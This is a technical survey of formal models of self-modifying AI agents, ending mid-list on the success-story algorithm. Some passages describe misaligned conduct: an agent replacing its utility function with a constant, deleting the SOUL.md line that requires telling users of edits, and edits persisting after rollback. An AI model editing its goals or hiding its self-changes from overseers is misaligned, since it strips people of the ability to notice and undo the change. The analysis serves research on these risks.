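# Formal models of self-modifying AI agents

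## What makes an agent self-modifying?

A self-modifying agent acts on its surroundings and can make lasting changes to the parameters, rules or objectives that produce its behaviour. Researchers have modelled such agents with tools from decision theory, logic, control theory and statistics, and no single formalism is standard. They study when such changes help the agent, whether a long series of changes converges, and whether the agent keeps its goals throughout.

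OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to a person's messages, files and calendar, is an everyday example of a self-modifying agent. Each installation has a text file, SOUL.md, that describes the agent's tone, opinions and limits. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, the software inserts this text into normal sessions, so it affects the model's behavior. The starting text, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to tell the user about any change. Suppose the agent deletes the template's line against sending half-baked replies and writes "answer at once, correct later". The next session starts from the new text, and the agent behaves differently even though the language model has not changed.

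Some agents edit their own instruction and memory files. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* gives one user's anecdote about an OpenClaw system that updates seven such files on its own. In the file about himself, he found a "strategic decision filter" that he had never dictated but that suited him well. By contrast, *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent whose OpenClaw-style SOUL.md ends with "Don't modify this file. Read only." That agent may still update its other files.

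*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) documents that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, places a project's instruction file in a message to the model, under a notice that these instructions override default behaviour. Editing a plain text file can therefore change the agent's rules.

### The agent and its environment

Most formal work starts from a loop in which the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept. The version below follows *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), which illustrates the loop with an agent that plays chess through a text interface.

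| Term | Meaning | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent sends out in one cycle | The text "Knight F3" |
| Percept | What the environment sends back | The new position and a reward |
| History | All actions and percepts so far, in order | Every move and reply since the start |
| Policy | A rule that gives an action for every history | "After these two opening moves, play Knight F3", and so on for every possible history |
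| Belief | Probabilities for the next percept, given the history and the action | "After Knight F3 the opponent brings out a knight with probability 0.6" |
| Utility function | A score between 0 and 1 for each history | 1 if the agent has just won, otherwise 0 |
| Discount factor | A number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later utility | With γ = 0.9, a win three cycles from now counts 0.9³ = 0.729 |
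| Expected value | Discounted utility, averaged according to the belief | A move that wins at once half the time, and otherwise never, is worth 0.5 |

With these numbers the agent should prefer the slow, certain win (0.729) to the gamble (0.5). In general, the value of taking action *a* after history *h* is

Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ V(hae) ]

where *e* is the next percept, *hae* is the history with the new action and percept added, *u* is the utility function, and E is the average under the agent's belief. V(hae) is the value of carrying on from there with whatever action the policy picks next. The definition is recursive: each value contains the value of the next step.

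In this basic loop, the agent's actions affect only the environment. Everitt and colleagues think this is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. A humanoid robot could plug itself into a terminal and patch its own code, or a Mars rover could drive into a rock and damage its computer. Either event would change what the machine does afterwards, but the basic loop cannot represent that change.

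### Changing state, learning, and changing the law

Everything that computes changes in some way, so "it changes itself" is too loose a test for self-modification. When a thermostat switches the heating on, its state changes but its law ("heat below 20 degrees") stays the same. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, writes this case as x_{t+1} = f(x_t), where the state *x* changes and the transition law *f* is fixed. A language model in the middle of a conversation ordinarily fits the same description. Its context grows with every message and its answers change as a result, but its weights, the stored numbers that turn input into output, stay fixed.

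Ordinary learning makes a lasting change to stored parameters under a fixed procedure. The usual procedure for neural networks is gradient descent:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t)

Gradient descent updates parameters by the rule θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss (a measure of error), ∇L for its gradient, which points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the step size. With a single parameter, a loss of θ² and a step size of 0.1, two updates take θ from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64. These updates permanently change the parameter but leave the rule, the step size and the loss function the same.

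If the program now halves its own step size, the next value is 0.576 instead of the 0.512 the old law would have given, and every later step will differ too. The program has changed its law of learning. An agent's law of choice can also change. Everitt and colleagues imagine their chess agent finding a bug that lets it submit a command to replace its own utility function with the constant 1.

Koch proposes telling the cases apart from outside by giving the system new tasks. If only its learned values have changed, it should learn the tasks roughly as it did before. If it has altered its learning procedure, the way it learns should change across many tasks. Koch reports no such experiment, and a large change in learned values might also make new tasks easier or harder, so the test would need careful controls.

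Authors differ over whether ordinary learning counts as self-modification. Koch considers it a shallow form if the learning mechanism is part of the system under study. Everitt and colleagues use a stricter definition, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm, illustrates its boundary.

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values and, after each action, updates that action's entry based on the result. For example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a left and a right lever, and each pull ends a round. Its table starts with 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right. It always pulls the lever with the higher entry, then moves that entry halfway toward the reward it receives. It first pulls left and gets a reward of 0. The left entry falls to 0.25, below the right entry, so the agent now prefers the right lever.

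Yet the agent's policy, meaning its rule from whole histories to actions, has not changed. Before the first pull, the rule already determined that the agent would begin with left, then go right if left gave a reward of 0 or stay with left if it gave a reward of 1 (the entry would then have risen to 0.75). One could write out this rule in advance for every possible history, and the agent follows it throughout. On Everitt and colleagues' account, Q-learning therefore makes no policy modification.

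In one formal model of policy modification, each action has two parts: what the agent does in the world and which policy it will run at the next step. Suppose an agent choosing between two levers installs the policy "always pull left" along with its first pull. If that pull yields no reward, the original policy would pull right next, but the installed policy pulls left. The agent has modified itself in the sense that its action now differs from what its original policy prescribes for the same history. This difference never arises in Q-learning, but it does in the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite beneficial.

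Some of the disagreement is only about words. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, defines a policy as a map from the agent's current summary of its history to actions, with a separate learning rule that picks policies as the history grows. By that definition, the lever agent switched policies when its table changed. Both descriptions fit the same program and lead to the same predictions about which lever the agent will pull.

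This ambiguity extends beyond one algorithm. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) also treats an agent as a function from histories to actions. It proves that any such agent, in any environment, can be redescribed as switching among other, base policies, and that infinitely many sets of base policies make this possible. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is revising its rules or following one large rule. To say that an agent modifies itself, we have to specify which component changed and which component changed it.

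### Where the agent ends

Whether an agent counts as self-modifying depends on the system boundary, the stated line between the agent and its surroundings. If the boundary contains only a neural network, training is modification from outside, because a separate program computes the corrections and writes them into the network's weights. If the boundary also contains that program, called the optimiser, the same computation is a system changing its own parameters.

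Koch insists that any claim of self-modification must state which of these systems it is about. Widening the system's boundary changes which system the claim is about, but gives the original network no new power. Stating the system helps prevent the common mistake of concluding that a model rewrites itself because a company's training pipeline updates it automatically.

Even if the choice of an agent's boundary is arbitrary, whether the agent is self-modifying is not arbitrary once that choice is stated. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) come close to saying that the whole question is arbitrary. They point out that one could draw the boundary of a learning program around its random-number generator and every layer of its network, or around the last few layers only, and that even the optimal policy depends on this choice. They extend the point to adaptivity.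 A rule that always gives the same output for the same input looks adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, and fixed if it does not. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

Whether OpenClaw counts as self-modifying depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. The language model alone modifies nothing, but the system made up of the model, the surrounding software and the text files modifies itself when the agent edits SOUL.md. If the owner changes the file in a text editor, an outsider has modified the agent. A harder case is when the owner asks in conversation for shorter answers and the agent rewrites the file in response. This counts as self-modification because the agent's own operation produced the edit, even though the reason for it came from outside. Koch grants that the boundary is porous for systems so closely coupled to their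 surroundings.

A boundary can also be too tight for its purpose. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested the effect of undoing an edit to an agent's self-description. The agent, built on GPT-4.1 mini, started with a description that stressed caution and uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that stressed quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories of users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original text but kept the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers on five tasks, including a suspicious payment and a security patch. The decisiveness score was 2.0 for the untouched agent, 7.0 with the edited text and memories, and 5.4 after the original text was restored. By this measure, (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68 of the shift remained.

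The experiment is small, and its outcome may be unsurprising, because an agent that remembered users asking for speed and complied would score the same way. It still shows why it matters where the agent's boundary is drawn. Anyone who defined the agent as the model plus its self-description would have concluded that it had been restored, even though stored information outside that boundary was still influencing its answers.

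### The fixed-interpreter objection

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that any program modifies itself. On this view, some fixed interpreter always reads the changing files and tables and acts on them, so what people call self-modification is only a change in that interpreter's data.

Turing (1950) asked how a learning machine's rules could change if they should describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the complete rules stay constant, and that learning changes only less ambitious rules, which hold temporarily. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it can be amended.

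Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, make the objection precise. They consider a neural network that can overwrite all of its own weights, and construct a second network with fixed weights and a large memory. The second network stores the first network's weights in its memory. At each step it reads them, computes what the first network would do, and writes the new weights back. The two networks give identical outputs for any sequence of inputs, so every such self-modifying network has an equivalent whose weights never change.

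The sceptic is right that a self-modifying program can be described as a fixed interpreter running changeable data, but that description leaves out which changes affect later changes. In the same paper, Kirsch and Schmidhuber set a self-modifying network to balance a pole on a moving cart and compared it with hill climbing, a method that adds random noise to the weights and keeps whatever works best. Changing the weights in hill climbing doesn't affect how the program generates the next change, because the recipe for the noise is fixed. The self-modifying network uses its current weights to compute the next changes to them. It improved faster, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that selection had favoured good ways of changing as well as good ways of balancing. The evidence is thin (five runs, and no advantage on a simpler task with two levers), but their explanation can't be expressed in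 terms of "fixed interpreter plus data", because that description fits both programs equally well.

Their system also had a fixed part, a rule that gave more running time to the versions that performed better. They leave open whether to call that rule a minimal optimiser. A system can be self-modifying even if it cannot change every part of itself.

In OpenClaw, the interpreter is clearly the model's weights and the software around them, and SOUL.md is data. But the lines of that file have different effects. If the agent rewrites the line about tone, its replies get shorter, whereas deleting the line about telling the user of any change affects every later edit, because the user may no longer hear of an edit in time to undo it.

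## How can one step of a self-modifying agent be written down?

Predicting what a self-modifying agent will do next requires knowing the state *x* of its environment, its parameters *p* and its reasoning state *m*. The parameters are the stored values or code that determine how the agent turns observations into actions. The reasoning state is the agent's current working information, including its estimates of its own performance. One step takes the joint state (x, p, m) to a new one, (x', p', m').

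The agent first chooses an action *a* using its parameters and reasoning state. The environment then changes and yields a new observation o'. The agent updates its reasoning state and, last, its parameters. If o' depends only on the new state of the environment, the probability of the whole change is a product of three factors:

P(x', m', p' | x, m, p, a) = E(x' | x, a) · C(m' | m, p, o') · S(p' | p, m', o')

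Each factor is a kernel, a rule that takes the inputs after the bar and assigns a probability to every possible result. If an update involves no chance, its kernel assigns probability 1 to a single result. E is the environment kernel. C is the metacognitive update, in which the agent monitors its own processing. S is the self-modification.

| Part of the step | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
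| Choice of action | p, m | a |
| Environment kernel E | x, a | x', which yields o' |
| Metacognitive update C | m, p, o' | m' |
| Self-modification S | p, m', o' | p' |

The table also shows that E cannot write p or m, so the world affects the agent only through observations. S cannot read x, so an agent with a thermometer stuck at 18 degrees will rewrite itself to suit a room at 18 degrees. No factor can depend on anything earlier than the current joint state, so anything the agent needs from earlier steps must be in p or m.

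An acceptance rule, the test that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect, belongs inside S. If the change fails the test, S returns the old parameters, so p' = p.

One can translate published models into this three-way split, though some fit only after changes. The split is not any single author's model.

### A learner that changes its own learning rate

Suppose an agent tracks a target that has just jumped from 0 to 10 and will stay there. Its action is to report its estimate *z*, which starts at 0. After each observation it moves the estimate by a fraction η of the error:

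z' = z + η(o' − z)

The learning rate η starts at 0.1. The agent also keeps a running average of its absolute error, which starts at 0 and gives equal weight to the old average and the new error:

m' = ½m + ½|o' − z|

Whenever m' exceeds 1, the agent doubles η, up to a maximum of 1.

Here p is the pair (z, η) and m is the running average. C has to read p because it compares the observation with z. S has to read o' to move z, and m' to determine whether to change η. S moves z at the old rate before making any change to η.

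| Step | Error | Average m' | Rate used | New estimate | Next rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 5.68 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4.32 | 5.71 | 0.8 | 9.136 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.864 | 3.287 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

With a fixed rate of 0.1, the fifth estimate would be only 4.10. Once the rate reaches 1, it stays there because S contains no instruction to lower it.

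### The order of updates

In the common form, S uses the average that C has just computed. The closest published form is in Ando's *Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (Part I)* (2025), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Its transition has three factors, labelled environment, self-modification and metacognition, but both internal updates use the old state. With these updates, the tracking agent would decide on its rate from the previous step's average. The first large error would then not trigger a doubling, because the old average is still 0.

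An agent can also revise its rule first and apply the revised rule to the same observation. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey of systems whose agents and surroundings adapt to one another, use this order for systems that revise their own way of evolving. With Y for the whole system and τ for the record of its activity, they write

Ω_{t+1} = Γ_t(Y_t, Ω_t, τ_t), then Y_{t+1} = Ω_{t+1}(Y_t, τ_t)

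where Ω is the mechanism that changes the system and Γ is the process that revises the mechanism. In the tracking example, the agent would double its rate to 0.2 on seeing the first error and use 0.2 straight away.

| Version of the tracking agent | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate fixed at 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 4.10 | 4.69 |
| S reads the old average | 1 | 1.9 | 3.52 | 6.11 | 9.22 | 10 |
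| S reads the new average | 1 | 2.8 | 5.68 | 9.14 | 10 | 10 |
| New rate applies at once | 2 | 5.2 | 9.04 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three self-modifying versions use the same doubling rule, but they reach the target after six, five and four steps. A bad reading would also affect the fastest version most. If the target had never moved and the first reading of 10 had been a sensor fault, that version would have jumped to 2, while the others would have moved only to 1.

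### What the agent can change

The single letter p covers everything from one number to the agent's standards for judging its own changes. Koch separates these contents by their role. Rules govern behaviour, mechanisms change rules, and criteria select or judge the changes. In symbols,

(x_{t+1}, O_{t+1}) = F(x_t, O_t, W_t), with O_t = (Φ_t, M_t, N_t)

where Φ stands for the rules, M for the mechanisms and N for the criteria. The letters clash with the ones above: Koch's *x* is the system's own ordinary state, which corresponds to m, and W is the environment. One function F does the work of both C and S, and the formula leaves out how the environment changes.

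Koch then sorts changes into four regimes by the deepest item they reach.

| Regime | Deepest item changed | Tracking example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | The agent reports 0 and stores nothing |
| Local | A low-level rule | z moves from 0 to 1 |
| Structural | A control rule, or a mechanism that changes rules | η goes from 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Evaluative | A criterion for judging changes | The threshold for doubling goes from 1 to 20 |

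The equation that updates z has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, in which an animal's association between two events strengthens by a fraction of the animal's prediction error. Koch classes the strength of the association as a low-level rule and the equation as the mechanism, so by analogy z can be called a rule too.

Whether a change is local or structural depends on how one describes the mechanism. Koch discusses a neural network that has learned a procedure for adapting to new tasks, and counts changes to the network's current state or local policy as local as long as that procedure stays fixed. By the same reasoning, doubling the rate would also be local if one described the whole tracking program as a single fixed procedure, as the fixed-interpreter sceptic would.

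Testing the agent on a new task, as Koch proposes, favours the structural description here. If the target jumps again, from 10 to 20, the agent reaches it in one step instead of five, because its way of learning has changed along with its estimate.

An evaluative change raises a further problem, because something has to judge the new criterion. Suppose the agent raises its threshold from 1 to 20. The average error in this example never gets that high, so slow learning would meet the new criterion and the agent would stay at a rate of 0.1. If it made this change to save computation, then saving computation was the criterion in force, which raises the question of what would justify changing that criterion. Koch answers that some standard has to stay fixed during each judgement, although a later judgement may revise it. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of an artificial system in this regime.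 When a company trains a model on human ratings, the designers set the criterion or a fixed higher standard governs it.

Control engineers divide p by engineering function. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, model an AI agent that steers a physical machine and can alter its own controller while running. Their augmented state is

ξ = (x, θ, σ, c, ζ, m)

where x is the state of the machine, θ the controller's adjustable parameters, σ an index for the active controller, c the workflow that connects components such as estimation and planning, ζ a description of the goal, and m the memory. In the common form, (θ, σ, c, ζ) together make up p.

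Eslami and Yu rank agents by how much of this the agent can change during operation. At level 1 it can change nothing. At level 2 it can change θ and has an evolving memory, at level 3 it can switch between ready-made controllers, at level 4 it can rearrange the workflow, and at level 5 it can revise the goal. Each level includes those below it. In their example of level 3, an agent calls a trajectory planner when it predicts a large tracking error. The trigger resembles the tracking agent's, but this agent swaps controllers instead of retuning one.

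Level 5 does not always reach Koch's evaluative regime, because an agent can change its goal without changing the criterion it uses to judge modifications. For example, a heating controller might lower its target temperature in summer but still judge every change to its own settings by the energy bill. Changing the goal also changes the criterion only if the agent uses the goal to judge its modifications.

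Eslami and Yu also allow delays, so each update may use old information, because calling a tool or running a model takes time. The common form can represent a delay only if m stores the information until the agent uses it. If the tracking agent sets its rate using an error average that is one step old, for example, it takes six steps instead of five. Eslami and Yu use the augmented state to derive limits on such delays and on the speed of adaptation and switching.

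Authors disagree about where memory belongs. Eslami and Yu let memory influence decisions but exclude it from the variables over which an agent has authority. Zong and colleagues put memory in the agent's "harness", the equipment around its language model, and count any change to the harness as evolution of the agent. A statistical model of self-modifying learners uses a finer division, with five parts. In Tallam's experiment, stored memories preserved most of a personality change after the original self-description was restored, which supports counting lasting memories as parameters. A scratch note that disappears when the task ends fits better in m.

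### Representing a rule and controlling it

Koch treats the depth of a change and the agent's access to what it changes as independent, because an agent may be able to change a rule it has no description of, or have a description of a rule it cannot change.

The tracking agent is blind in Koch's sense. Its average measures the size of its errors, but nothing in m describes the learning rate or what the rate does. The agent still controls the rate, simply by doubling whatever number it finds.

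An agent could also have an extra entry in m that holds a copy of η, and could report this number to its owner. If S never reads the entry, the agent represents its rate, but the entry has no effect on S. Koch gives the human example of a person who has a detailed map of the connections in their own brain but still could not strengthen a chosen synapse at will.

Koch calls a modification reflexive when a representation of the rule or the mechanism helps cause it. The tracking agent's modification would be reflexive if the agent calculated that, at a rate of 0.1, it would take 22 steps to come within 1 of the target after a jump of 10, and chose a higher rate for that reason.

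To tell these cases apart, Koch recommends measuring what a system represents, what it can modify, and whether its representations help cause its modifications. In software, one could test the causal link by altering the stored description. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 and someone changes the agent's record of it to 0.4. A blind agent's rate still goes to 0.2, while the rate of an agent that doubles the recorded value goes to 0.8.

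The same example shows a risk of reflexive change: an error in the agent's self-description can become an error in its parameters. Koch cites psychological experiments in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made, and expects that a system's picture of itself will normally differ from its actual organisation. An AI agent's fluent account of how it works is therefore weak evidence that it can change itself in the way it describes, or that it would use the account if it changed itself.

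### EG-MRSI and its safety claims

Ando makes stronger claims for a three-factor model than the other authors do. In the abstract, Ando describes an agent, EG-MRSI, that can overwrite its own learning algorithm "under formally bounded risk".

The agent has a hidden state *h* and a metacognitive vector v = (c, e, n), whose entries are its confidence, its predicted error and the novelty it expects. An "emotion potential" turns these into a motivation to change:

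f(v) = exp(exp(1.2c − 0.8e + 0.6n)) − 1

The self-modification operator takes h, v and the gradient of f, and returns a new hidden state. In the common form, v is part of m, while h mixes parameters with working information. There is no explicit action and no separate environment state. The next observation depends directly on h, so the agent's hidden state must carry any lasting effect of its behaviour on the world.

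The agent modifies itself only if its hidden state carries enough information about the feedback it receives and the gradient of f is "strictly positive". With the potential f that Ando chose, the second condition has the same outcome in every state. The gradient is always a positive number times the fixed vector (1.2, −0.8, 0.6), so its signs never change. At Ando's starting values of (0.5, 1, 0), it is about (2.23, −1.49, 1.11). The condition always holds if only the gradient's length has to be positive, but if every entry has to be positive, it never holds and the agent never modifies itself.

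The safety argument assumes that the program clips the gradient at a maximum size and that the operator is Lipschitz in h. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if the difference between two outputs is never more than L times the difference between their inputs. These assumptions do not limit the size of a self-modification. An operator that adds 1,000 to the hidden state at every step satisfies both, because it does not change the distance between any two hidden states.

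Ando also states a lemma on which the argument for improvement rests: each self-modification raises the agent's capability by at least a fixed multiple of the gradient signal. The proof sketch derives this minimum from Lipschitz conditions, but these only set a maximum on how much a function's output can change. For a counterexample, let an agent's capability be 10 − |h|, or 0 if that is negative, and let the operator add the signal to h. Both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so according to the lemma, a signal of 1 should raise capability by at least 1. But an agent at h = 5 moves to h = 6, and its capability falls from 5 to 4.

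The lemma might hold if we also assumed that the operator always moves in a direction that improves capability, but that would assume the desired result. Ando leaves safety certificates and rollback (returning to an earlier version) to a second part of the work. Without them, clipping and smoothness do not establish bounded risk.

Ando's agent also invents its own goals. It keeps those that offer enough room for improvement and that an external "utility oracle" scores at zero or above. Ando assumes this oracle exists and doesn't construct it, although the model depends on it to keep the goals acceptable. The update rule can add goals to the accepted set but never removes them.

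### When the environment can reach inside the agent

The common form assumes that the environment kernel writes neither p nor m. This means that once we know p, m' and o', knowing more about the environment should not help us predict p'. A power surge can break this condition. Suppose one resets the tracking agent's rate from 0.8 to 0.1 after step 3. The agent's next estimate is then 6.112 instead of 9.136, and nothing in its observations or reasoning state explains the change.

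Everitt and colleagues objected that the basic loop leaves out such changes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) starts from a similar objection and surveys the obstacles to reasoning well when an agent is part of the world it reasons about.

The assumption is easiest to relax for memory. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* keeps the code fixed but lets the environment write the agent's memory. The environment's output at each step becomes the agent's next memory, so the environment replaces C.

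This gives the environment a good deal of control even if it never changes the parameters directly. If the environment reset the tracking agent's error average to 0 just before each self-modification, the agent would never double its rate. It would be at 4.10 after five steps, the same as a learner that cannot modify itself.

An agent can sometimes detect that its memory has been altered, because a recorded action that it would not have taken shows that the record is false. But Orseau and Ring prove that the environment can evade this check repeatedly. For example, after the agent has accurately recorded ten steps, the environment might delete the last five entries and change the observation in the newest remaining one. Every recorded action is still one that the agent would have chosen, so the check does not detect the changes.

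A reliable clock would expose entries missing from the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring argue that even with a clock, some environments could alter a reward-seeking agent's memory without limit, because its behaviour becomes predictable enough to forge. They expect an agent that always seeks new knowledge to be harder to fool, with only finitely many changes going undetected. They argue for these claims about clocks but do not fully prove them.

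Self-modification makes the check less reliable. Orseau and Ring note that an agent whose code can change cannot assume that its past self would have acted as it does now. For example, once the tracking agent's rate has reached 0.8, its record still shows a first estimate of 1, but at its present rate it would have estimated 8. It would reject a true memory as fake unless it had also kept a trustworthy record of its old parameters.

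Their most surprising result concerns chance. Imagine two levers and an environment that notes which lever the agent pulls on the second step. From then on it pays 1 for pulling the other lever and 0 for pulling the same one. After every unpaid pull it also resets the agent's memory to the same content. An agent that chooses without randomness, always doing the same thing in the same memory state, pulls the same lever forever and earns nothing. A coin-flipper earns ½ per step on average. In the common form, an agent could avoid this trap by counting its steps in m and trying the other lever later. The environment's control of memory is what makes randomness necessary. (For a larger number *n* of possible actions, Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average as 1/n, but their construction actually pays 1 − 1/n, which makes the advantage larger.)

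The next assumption to drop is that the agent controls its own code. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) begin with an agent that outputs an action and its next policy together, much as in the model of policy modification by Everitt and colleagues. They then weaken the agent's control by letting it only propose a next policy, while the environment returns the one that actually runs. OpenClaw works this way if the owner reviews each edit to SOUL.md before the next session. The common form can cover this case if we add a fourth factor that turns the proposed parameters into the actual ones and may depend on x'.

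This model lets an agent anticipate that people will repair or upgrade it. It also rules out a reward-seeking agent that eventually does as well as every other agent in every environment. Because the environment has access to the agent's code, Orseau and Ring can construct, for any agent, an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

So far a separate, infinitely powerful device has run the agent's code. In Orseau and Ring's final model the environment runs it as well, and the value of a history of agent states becomes

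V(π_{<t}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) [ γ_t u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t}) ]

Here π_t is the state of the agent at step t, π_{<t} is the sequence of states before it, the sum runs over all possible next states, u is the utility function, and γ_t is the weight on step t. The single kernel ρ replaces E, C and S. It also includes the agent's choice of action, which no longer appears separately. The designers choose only the initial program, up to a maximum length.

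Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. The agent is a block of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Small patterns can drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to produce ways of avoiding them.

The same rule updates every cell, whether the agent is rewriting part of itself or a stray pattern is damaging it. An observer must draw a boundary around the agent on the grid and trace which cells caused a change to tell self-modification from damage. Orseau and Ring warn that this boundary may soon blur, because the agent can drift away from its original cells or spread into its surroundings.

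To predict such a world accurately, an agent must also predict its own future behaviour. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) agree in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the embedded model fits the real world better, but they show that an agent reasoning by formal logic can run into trouble when it treats its future selves as an ordinary part of the environment. In one of their cases, such faulty reasoning lets the agent put off an important task forever.

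## When does changing itself help an agent adapt?

The tracking agent gained from raising its learning rate because its target jumped once and its readings were exact. Suppose instead that every reading is the true target plus independent random noise, and that the target stays put after the jump. At a fixed rate r, the error after each step is (1 − r) times the old error plus r times the new noise. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the variance V of the estimate settles where

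V = (1 − r)² V + r² σ², so V = σ² · r / (2 − r)

The variance of the estimate is σ²/19 at a rate of 0.1 and σ² at a rate of 1, because at a rate of 1 the agent just repeats its latest reading. The doubling rule therefore helps once, by bringing the estimate quickly to the new target, but then leaves the agent with 19 times the variance it would have had at its original rate.

The rule can double the rate even without a jump. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average absolute error is about 0.8 even for a perfect estimate. That is close enough to the threshold of 1 that a few unlucky readings can trigger the rule. The signs of the errors would be a better signal. Successive errors tend to share a sign when the estimate lags behind a target that has moved, and tend to alternate when a high rate makes the estimate follow the noise. An agent that raised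 its rate in the first case and lowered it in the second could undo its earlier increases.

Several models help clarify when self-modification is useful. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a machine that resets its own parameters when its essential variables move outside safe limits. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) gives a procedure for undoing changes that have not helped. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) models agents that are penalized for every step of thought.

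| Condition | Model that supplies it | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that tracks performance | Ashby's ultrastable system | The agent changes when it is doing well, or fails to change when it is doing badly |
| A better setting within reach | The success-story algorithm | The agent makes and undoes changes forever |
| Change faster than the environment's drift | Ashby's ultrastable system | Each solution is out of date when the agent finds it |
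| Deliberation that costs less than it gains | The meta-BAMDP of Godara and Alemán | The agent thinks its profits away |
| A way to undo bad changes | The success-story algorithm | A change that helped once goes on doing harm |

### Ashby's ultrastable system

Ashby wanted to explain how a brain made of mechanical parts could learn. His standard example was a kitten that may at first walk almost into a fire but later sits at a comfortable distance. He treated adaptation as a kind of stability. An animal is adapted if its essential variables, the quantities its survival depends on, stay within their limits while it interacts with its surroundings.

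An ultrastable system achieves this with two feedback loops. In the first, the system and its environment act on each other under fixed parameters. The second abruptly changes a parameter only when a variable reaches a critical state, and it repeats this until the system's behaviour stays within bounds. In the common form, whenever a variable crosses its bound, S draws new parameters more or less at random, without using any information about which ones would work. Otherwise, S returns the old parameters.

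Ashby built such a machine, the homeostat. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre. A stepping switch in each unit sets the strength and direction of the incoming currents. Each switch has 25 positions, so the machine has 25⁴ = 390,625 settings. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch steps to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

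In one test with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the homeostat pushed its magnet away from the centre. Three new settings failed and the fourth worked. In another test he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had thought of only after building the machine. The machine found a setting that was stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when he removed the fibre.

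Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary autopilot. An autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will respond to a small roll by rolling the plane further, and will keep doing so however far the plane rolls. A homeostat with the same faulty connection would also make things worse at first, but at a critical angle it would start trying other settings.

The comparison assumes that the plane survives the search. Ashby admitted that his machine could not cope with an environment in which one step too far is suddenly fatal. The machine also needs its critical states to be in the right places. He drew a parallel with a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother more than once found her leaning against a hot stove, and her behaviour did not change because the damage produced no signal.

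Whether changing itself helps the machine also depends on timing. If it waits too briefly between trials, it abandons good settings before they have had time to work, and if it waits too long, a bad setting may do serious damage. Suppose that one setting in ten is stable and each trial takes three seconds, so that a search lasts 30 seconds on average. If the environment changes in some new way every ten seconds, most searches will still be running when the next change comes. A search can still succeed if the changes repeat. When Ashby switched one connection back and forth between two positions, the homeostat eventually hit on a setting that was stable under both and stopped changing.

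Such luck soon runs out as the demands multiply. Ashby supposed that a setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, independently of the others, and that finding one for a single environment takes a second on average. The time to find a setting that suits N environments is then

T = 10^N / 10 seconds

This comes to 100 seconds for three environments and over 300 billion years for twenty.

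Adding parts has a similar effect if they must all succeed together. If 20 parts each have a one in ten chance of finding a good setting on each trial, and one failure makes them all start again, the search takes 10²⁰ trials on average. If each part can keep its good setting while the others go on searching, the average is about 35. Ashby thought that a fully connected homeostat of a hundred units would have practically no chance of adapting, and proposed building large systems from partly independent parts. The parts cannot be fully independent, because some activities need coordination. Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture on Ashby's theory, calls a system made of ultrastable subsystems "multistable", and notes that the mechanisms in real organisms have yet to be specified.

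The homeostat also keeps no record of what has worked. If it adapts to one environment, then to a second, and is then returned to the first, it usually has to adapt all over again.

### The success-story algorithm

The success-story algorithm gives an agent a record of its changes and a test for reversing them. Schmidhuber and colleagues designed it for an agent that lives once, without resets, and collects rewards along the way. It works as follows:

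1. Before each change, the agent saves the old values of the parameters concerned on a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest entry first.
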